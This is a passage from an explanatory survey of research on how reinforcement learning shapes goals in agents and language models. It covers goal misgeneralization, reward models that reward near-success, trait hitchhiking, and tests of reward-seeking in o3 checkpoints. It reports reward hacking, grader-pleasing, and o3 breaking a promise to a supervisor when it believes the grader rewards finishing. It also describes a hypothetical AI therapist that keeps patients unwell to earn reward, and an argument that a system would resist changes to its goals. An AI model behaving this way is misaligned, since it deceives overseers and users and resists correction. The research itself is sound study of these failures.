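Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In their controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence, neither too easy nor too hard. They point out that studies finding no new abilities mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well.

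### Successes that do not lead to learning

A model may fail to learn from a problem even after solving it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Many of these problems never produced a success during training. Of those that did, roughly half still had a success rate below 10% at the end.

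The unlearnable problems still lagged behind the others when the researchers reused earlier correct attempts so that every problem had one correct attempt and seven wrong ones in each update. Using groups of 64 attempts, weakening the limits on how far an update can change the policy, and training on correct solutions written by another model did not close the gap either.

Chen, He and Zhao found that correct attempts at problems a model almost never solves called for different weight changes from those for other problems, so improvement on other problems did not carry over to them. The reasoning in these attempts was also often incoherent or wrong, and rewarding the right answer in such cases reinforces that reasoning.

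In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that outcome reward strengthens a step only if success is more likely with the step than without it. A correct step can fail this condition if the model is not yet good enough at the steps that follow.

Suppose a model gets the right answer only 2% of the time when it begins a proper derivation, because it makes mistakes later on, but 10% of the time when it guesses from the form of the question. Training will then favor guessing. If the correct step instead gives a clear advantage at every stage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the solution's length.

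### Supplying a first success

Qu and colleagues looked for ways to train on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They first tried an entropy bonus, but the model's choices became increasingly random, and it solved no more problems than with ordinary training. The bonus rewards variety whether or not it leads toward an answer, and on these problems there was very little reward for correct answers to counteract it.

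Allowing larger updates toward rare successes also made the model more random. Qu and colleagues explain that a single update on an unusual solution lowers the model's confidence in its usual tokens without teaching it the new solution. Training directly for pass@k did not help either, because a problem with no successes has an estimated pass@k of zero.

As a remedy, the researchers propose Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each problem, they look for the shortest beginning from which the model succeeds at least once. They then train the model on an equal mix of problems with and without this help. The model has to write the rest of the solution itself, and the reward still depends only on the final answer.

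The table gives results on the original hard problems and on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

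Ordinary training on the hard problems raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, so the model could learn to solve some of them. Adding easy problems undid most of this gain. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward and makes little progress on the rest. POPE made the largest difference to pass@1 on the hard problems when easy problems were mixed in, which is closer to how developers usually train models.

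POPE resembles starting *Montezuma's Revenge* near the end of a recording, since both methods put the learner in a state from which it can reach the reward. However, POPE does not gradually shorten the partial solution it gives the model. Qu and colleagues suggest that it works anyway because models often go back over earlier steps while reasoning, so they also practice the part they were given. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention the partial solution. The model then did better on problems with a partial solution and worse on problems without one.

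The same written solutions were much less useful when the model was trained to imitate them in full. That training left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered the model's HMMT score to 24.5%.

Other researchers have had better results with a small amount of imitation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find out how hard each problem was for it. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's abilities, and afterward used GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

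The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. There were 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. The totals imply that there were also 38 cases in which a model could no longer solve a problem it could solve before.

This is good evidence that a curriculum can extend what a model solves, but not that reinforcement learning can do so on its own, since the teacher supplied new reasoning. Some of the starting scores also seem low. Qwen3-8B had a pass@256 of only 12% on AIME 2025, while Qu and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 48% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model versions and test conditions differed, but the gap could mean that some failures came from the length or format of the answers, in which case part of the improvement would not be new mathematical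 ability.

### What the starting model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that efficient learning depends on the starting model's coverage of good answers. For each answer y to a prompt x, they divide the probability under the best policy, π*, by the probability under the starting model, π₀. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

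C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

If the best policy gives a particular correct proof half the time and the starting model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, C is at least 50,000. C is roughly the number of answers we would have to sample from the starting model to get a good one by chance.

For some algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers, the number of answers that must be scored does not depend on C. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw more samples from the model as C grows, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. Learning therefore takes impractically long if the starting model gives good answers a negligible probability.

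The proof covers a simplified type of model and learners that can only sample from it. POPE adds outside information, which can make a good continuation much more likely than it was from the original prompt. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores one token at a time needs good coverage only of individual tokens. For an agent that chooses at random in the maze of 20 forks, C is about a million for the whole route but only 2 at each fork.

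### From skills to goals

These experiments measure skills, such as solving a problem or combining several operations. Applying their results to goals requires assuming that reward can strengthen a model's pursuit of a goal only if the model already pursues it in some of its sampled behavior. This is plausible because the policy gradient is computed only from behavior the model has sampled. Even then, attempts that pursue the goal must receive more reward than those that do not.

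A model's success rate at a goal is a poor guide to how often it pursues that goal. A model asked for a difficult proof may look for one in every attempt and never find it. A coding agent may be able to save electricity but almost never try, because its tasks give it no reason to think about electricity.

An instruction in the prompt can raise the probability of behavior that would otherwise be too rare to reinforce, much as the partial solution does in POPE. If developers tell the coding agent to save electricity wherever it can, it may do so in most attempts from the start, and training can then reward the attempts that save the most.

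The agent may still learn only to follow this instruction better, making it a goal-conditioned policy with no lasting goal of saving electricity. Developers could test this by removing the instruction and checking whether the agent still saves electricity. In POPE, a change in the prompt's wording improved performance with help but weakened it without help, which is some reason not to assume that the behavior will carry over. Developers who want the goal to persist could also train the agent on tasks without the instruction, as POPE includes its hard problems without help, and reward saving electricity there too.

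A goal is hard to reinforce directly if the model rarely or never pursues it during reinforcement learning, but the model might still acquire it in other ways. Wang and colleagues' models learned to solve longer problems by training only on single operations, and habits that each earn reward separately might similarly combine into the pursuit of a new goal. Developers can also train a model to imitate examples of behavior it would almost never produce by itself.

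## Keys, chests and subgoals that outlast their purpose

A language model might acquire a new goal by combining habits that each earned reward separately. One of those habits might also become a goal itself, and the model might keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The best-known test of whether training can turn an instrumental goal into a terminal one uses a small maze game.

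### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Picking up a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

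In the test levels, the agent routinely took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detours earned no reward, and because later rewards were discounted, they lowered the agent's return. Occasionally the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so while chests remained closed.

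Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this proxy because it was less sparse than the intended objective but still correlated with it during training.

Through the value function, training can strengthen key collecting without rewarding it. Suppose one key is left in a level. Early in training, an agent that doesn't yet have the key goes on to open a chest in 10% of episodes, and an agent that has it does so in 50%. Picking up the key then raises the expected return from 0.1 to 0.5, an advantage of 0.4. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1 when the expected return was 0.5, an advantage of 0.5. The policy gradient therefore strengthens both actions by similar amounts. Credit assignment is working correctly, because keys are that valuable in the training levels.

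The agent may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may have learned a habit of going to keys without learning when to stop. Every key was useful in training, so the agent had no chance to learn to tell useful keys from useless ones. It also tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which it could not collect again. This suggests that it was responding to how keys look.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

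Keys and Chests is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has instead failed to carry its skills over.

To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's moves. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function, or it is a simple device that responds to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but its moves are more probable under the first explanation than the second. The researchers tested this definition on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.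 The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

They also ran the maze experiment, in which the prize, a piece of cheese, is always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner did not prevent this. The region had to be quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

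In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels reduced it further.

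The CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies. The value function gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the position that its value function rated highest. The policy's proxy was apparently moving right, while the value function's was being at the wall.

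The end of a CoinRun level is just where the coin happens to be, whereas a key is a means of opening a chest. Shields are also a means in an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It earns nothing for picking up a shield, but when a monster catches an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters.

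The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It partly adjusted, with behavior between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes, because its training included periods without monsters.

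### How much variety an agent needs

The 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply to every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of Keys and Chests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, where collecting too many keys hurt performance. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of levels were the second type. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with cheese usually in one corner, but only 1% in a maze where the proxy was a dish.

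Ordinary training maximizes average return, which barely changes if an agent fails on rare levels. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, failing all of those levels lowers average return by at most 0.01. Training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a remedy that selects training levels by regret, which is how much more the best policy would earn in a level than the current policy does. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret in levels with few chests, so the program gives it more of those levels. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum possible is also close to optimal under any mix of the available levels.

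This method usually helped in the experiments. When the program could calculate regret exactly, the most flexible version was robust for every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. But calculating regret exactly required a program that could solve each level. When the same version estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had earned in the level, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. Agents seldom earn a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the program underestimates how much better they could do. Sparse reward can therefore also make a leftover subgoal harder to detect.

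### Training on one goal after another

A curriculum may reward an easier goal before the intended one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest test of what happens to the earlier goal. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other move.

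The researchers first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. In the second stage, the mazes contained only the new goal object.

Brown and Young measured the agents' preferences by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, and some objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on. The agents had never had to choose between objects in these stages, so their choices might have been inconsistent.

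The choices were mostly coherent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This check also covered 190 agents from another experiment, in which some mazes contained an unrewarded object.

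Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Existing preferences could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and shape. The agent pursues a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on a goal changes the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 1, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn.

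| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.5. The second stage only has to add another 0.5, split between red and cross. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of diamonds. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking". In the full model, features differ in how easy they are to learn, and shapes are generally easier than colors.

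The last two rows of the table differ only in the order of training. Brown and Young found that order had an effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it accounted for little of the overall variation. The full model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage. An agent's earlier goal therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the two goals mattered much less. Each combination of goals had only one training run, and all the agents used the same algorithm and type of network.

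Changing the goal object also differs from rewarding a true subgoal, because reaching a diamond never helps an agent reach a cross. Suppose a developer first rewards an agent for collecting keys and then only for opening chests. Keys are still useful in the second stage, so training continues to strengthen key collecting. This could make that habit last longer than a preference for diamonds.

However, the keys are also still present, so the agent loses time whenever it collects one it doesn't need. In Brown and Young's second stage, there were usually no old goal objects to waste time on. This difference seems to matter, because in their equations, when an unrewarded object is in the maze, the gradient contains a term that lowers the object's value. This term shrinks toward zero as the agent stops choosing the object. A closer test would reward keys first and chests later, and vary how many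 of the second-stage levels contain useless keys.

### Reward for being almost there

In Keys and Chests, the agent learned the wrong behavior from a correct reward. The reward function itself can also be wrong, if it rewards the agent for being in a promising position as though that were an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how this happens in reward models, which learn a reward function from people's choices between examples of behavior.

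Suppose a person compares two short clips of a game. In one, the character has climbed most of a ladder that leads to a key, and in the other it is standing on the floor. The character earns no points in either clip, but the person prefers the first because the character is closer to the key. A common type of reward model is trained as if people judged clips only by the reward earned in them, so it learns to treat being on the ladder as rewarding in itself. The person was instead judging the clips by value, which is the reward they expect later.

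Marklund and colleagues prove that a model trained on human comparisons can learn value instead of reward. This happens when people compare single moves from the same state and judge them by both immediate and expected future reward. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, provided that the comparisons connect all the states. When people compare longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

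Even slight confusion can be harmful. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and each attempt to move to the intermediate state succeeds with only a small probability ε. In the intermediate state, the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move to the final state. The final state gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

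With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, the best policy always tries to move on and earns about 0.97 points per step on average. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 5 points for the intermediate state. Under this model, staying there earns 5 points per step, while continuing to the final state earns only about 1.03, because the agent then spends most of its time in the common state. So the agent stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above about 1 point, or 1% of the final reward, would have the same effect.

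This happens because the agent can rarely revisit the high-reward state but can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that is only a step toward it. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because, without discounting, it gives no extra reward to an agent that stays where it is. A reward model that has learned to output a state's value as its reward, however, rewards the agent on every step it spends in the promising state.

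Marklund and colleagues use this idea to explain the behavior of the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent from a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. Getting the key would have stopped the agent from collecting the learned reward for being close to the key.

They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients often practice resisting a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward each short success. A patient who recovers no longer needs therapy, so the system could earn more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient.

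More training on the same reward would not move the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* off the ladder, because the reward favors the wrong behavior, as in CoastRunners. The key-collecting agent, in contrast, would earn more under its training reward if it ignored useless keys, so training on levels with useless keys can correct its behavior.

### Whether useful things become ends in themselves

Subgoals may persist because training strengthens behavior without recording why it was useful. If keys always open chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake acts the same as one that values them for opening chests, and both receive the same updates. Early habits may also become harder to replace as later ones come to depend on them. In an online debate on this question, one participant compared subgoals to employees. An organization hires employees for a purpose and can usually dismiss them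 when they stop helping, but some become hard to remove and start to influence the organization's goals.

Psychologists have described something similar in people. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier needs but can become independent of them. For example, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. *Subgoal Stomp*, an entry in an online wiki about AI, describes someone who wants money to live better but, after years of hard work, cares only about money.

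Such examples show that a motive can outlast one of its causes, but the sailor may also have enjoyed the sea from the beginning. Participants in the online debate pointed out that many people never come to love their jobs, however long they depend on them, and that people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it. So people do not always come to value a useful activity for its own sake, and they value some activities that way from the start.

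The opposing argument is that an agent that can plan works out its means again in each new situation. In a level with ten keys and three chests, it would see that it needs only three keys. People often behave this way. Someone who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste will keep eating it. Developers could test an agent that understands instructions in a similar way, by telling it that a subgoal no longer helps and seeing whether it stops pursuing it.

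*Subgoal Stomp* makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would not let its goals change, because it would then be less likely to achieve its present goals. This assumes that the system already has the intended goal and can influence its own training. The argument does not apply to an agent like the one in Keys and Chests, which may never have had opening chests as a separate goal to protect.

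Planning also depends on learned estimates when an agent can't work out all the consequences of its actions. The Go program KataGo planned carefully but still lost large rings of stones, because it relied on its value network for positions beyond the reach of its search. Similarly, an agent whose value function overrates keys may plan to collect useless ones. Planning removes useless subgoals more reliably when the agent can look far enough ahead to find that they don't lead to reward.

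In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that an agent pursuing an instrumental goal has reason to avoid interfering with other useful subgoals. For example, an agent that wants a key to open a chest has a reason not to damage the chest, while an agent that wants keys for their own sake has no such reason. If they are right, a subgoal that persists as a terminal goal may lose the limits that made it relatively safe.

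Varied training is the best-supported remedy in these experiments. It worked for coins, keys and shields when training included enough situations where the proxy failed. But it can penalize a useless subgoal only in situations where the agent still pursues it, so developers have to include those situations in training or have a program that can find them.

### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model ignores a key it doesn't need. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

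The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones took it toward the key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

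The model ignored the useless key in most runs without any training on these grids, which somewhat supports the view that agents capable of reasoning can drop useless subgoals. Its remaining attraction to keys is harder to explain. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games from its earlier training. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered. Neither explanation requires the model to value keys for their own sake. Replacing the key with an object without those associations, such as a pebble, would help test the first explanation, and telling the model that the key is useless would help test the second.

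## OpenAI's o3 and whether varied training teaches models to please the grader

Varied training levels taught agents to stop collecting useless keys, but variety may strengthen a different proxy. A language model trained on many kinds of tasks gets its rewards from graders, which are programs or other models that score its answers. The intended objective changes from task to task, but satisfying the grader earns reward in all of them. If each task rewards its own objective only rarely, training may strengthen a general disposition to please the grader more than it strengthens any of the separate objectives.

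Reward can do this only if the disposition already influences some of the model's attempts. An equation from evolutionary biology makes this condition exact.

### How training selects a trait

A trait here is any property of a model's outputs that we can score, such as whether an answer restates the question. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how much a trait changes in one training step. Let s be an output's trait score, and let ω be its probability after the step divided by its probability before. The trait's average level is E[s] before the step and E[ωs] after it, with both averages taken over the old model's outputs. The average of ω is 1, so

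change in trait level = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities vary together. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. His full equation has a second term for changes in the trait score of the same output. That term is zero for properties of text, such as whether an answer restates the question, because the same text has the same properties whichever version of the model wrote it.

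Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and a training step makes the two correct ones more likely.

| Answer | Correct | Restates the question (s) | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| C | No | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| D | No | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The share of answers that restate the question rises from 0.75 to 0.85, and the covariance is (1.4 + 1.4 + 0.6)/4 − 0.75 = 0.10. The reward depended only on correctness, but restating the question was more common among correct answers. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. One cause is that every token of a correct answer gets the same credit.

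If none of the four answers restated the question, s would be zero for all of them and the covariance would be zero too. Reward therefore cannot select a trait that never appears. It also does little to make a very rare trait common. If a step doubles the probability of every output with a one-in-a-million trait, the trait still appears in only two outputs in a million. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to motivations, arguing that exploration determines which of them the reward ever evaluates.

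However, all outputs depend on the same network weights, so an update that reinforces one behavior can make another far more likely, even if the second behavior appeared in no sampled attempt. The equation includes this change, because ω covers every possible output, but it doesn't show what caused it.

### A model that learned to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a trait that had no effect on reward. GRPO made the trait more common when it appeared more often in good answers, and less common when it appeared more often in bad ones.

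They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In each prompt, the user gave a hint by saying that another person had suggested one of the options. The share of training questions with a correct hint ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers gave it 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

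| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following nearly every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 6 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so copying helps a model that can't yet do the arithmetic only if the hints are right more often than that. Doing the arithmetic would eventually have earned more reward, since models trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, while a model that always copies is only as accurate as its hints. The runs that ended in copying had settled on a reward that was easier to reach, like the boat that keeps looping instead of finishing the course. Other runs with equally accurate hints didn't end in copying, so chance early in training probably mattered.

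Copying a correct hint also causes the model to earn the reward, whereas the trait in the simulation only appeared alongside good answers.

In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a 2-billion-weight model during 20 steps of training on grade-school mathematics. Patterns that initially accompanied correct answers generally strengthened, and those that initially accompanied wrong answers generally weakened.

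The Price equation closely matched the measured changes in all these experiments. A close match is to be expected, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast them.

### Forecasting which habits spread

A forecast has to use only what we can measure before reinforcement learning starts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights that generated more than 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning. Its rule for how much more common a behavior becomes in each batch of training is

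gain = constant × frequency × average advantage

This follows from the Price equation if a small update changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage A, so that ω = 1 + cA. The average advantage of all outputs is zero, so Cov(ω, s) = c · E[As]. For a trait that is either present or absent, E[As] is the trait's frequency times the average advantage of the outputs that have it.

Suppose one habit appears in 20% of attempts and has an average advantage of 0.1, while another appears in 0.1% of attempts and has an average advantage of 1. Each batch initially reinforces the first habit 20 times as much as the second, although the first is only a tenth as useful. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among its main ideas, and the frequency term produces them.

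The rarer habit grows by 1% of its size per batch, compared with 0.1% for the more common one. It would catch up after about 590 batches if the advantages stayed fixed, but a useful habit raises the average reward as it spreads, which shrinks its advantage. Forecasts from the starting model should therefore become less reliable as training goes on.

### Why variety could favor pleasing the grader

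Suppose each kind of task has its own trick for earning reward, which the model uses in 10% of its attempts at that task. In 1% of attempts at every kind of task, the model instead works out what the grader probably rewards and does that. Both approaches have the same average advantage. The table shows how often each appears in a batch of 10,000 attempts, split equally among the kinds of task.

| Kinds of task | Attempts that use any one trick | Attempts that consider the grader |
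|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

The ten attempts that use a trick reinforce it only in its own kind of task. If thinking about the grader carries over between tasks, all 100 attempts that involve it reinforce it everywhere. With 100 kinds of task, thinking about the grader gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick, although it started out ten times rarer within each task. If it had started at 0.1%, it would have needed 100 kinds of task to get as much reinforcement as one trick, so a habit that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many kinds of task.

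A toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar boundary between the two outcomes, an almost straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general theory. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

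A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that variety has this effect only if updates transfer between environments. If a model learns to think about graders separately in each kind of task, the reinforcement for that habit is split among tasks, just as it is for the tricks. The comment also suggests that reward-seeking might do better than its initial success implies, because a model that reasons about reward may try more effective strategies and so improve faster.

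Varied training alone doesn't favor pleasing the grader over pleasing the user, because "do what the user wants" is also a strategy that applies to every task. When graders reward what users want, both strategies earn the same reward. Pleasing the grader has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, or where what it rewards is easier to work out than what the user wants. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which strategy was more common at the start of training.

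### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended objective behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

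The researchers taught models the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though certain facts were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply copy behavior it had read about. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be a poor test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

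They began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a for-loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users want them too. The researchers therefore taught two copies of each model opposite facts:

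- Copy 1 learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
- Copy 2 learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

If copy 1 writes comprehensions 80% of the time and copy 2 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, and compared those three authorities with one another.

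To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the researchers think this version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the others.

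They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers note that these results match Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had internalized the cheating.

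### The shift toward the grader in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

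On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority the researchers set against the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

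A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

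| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

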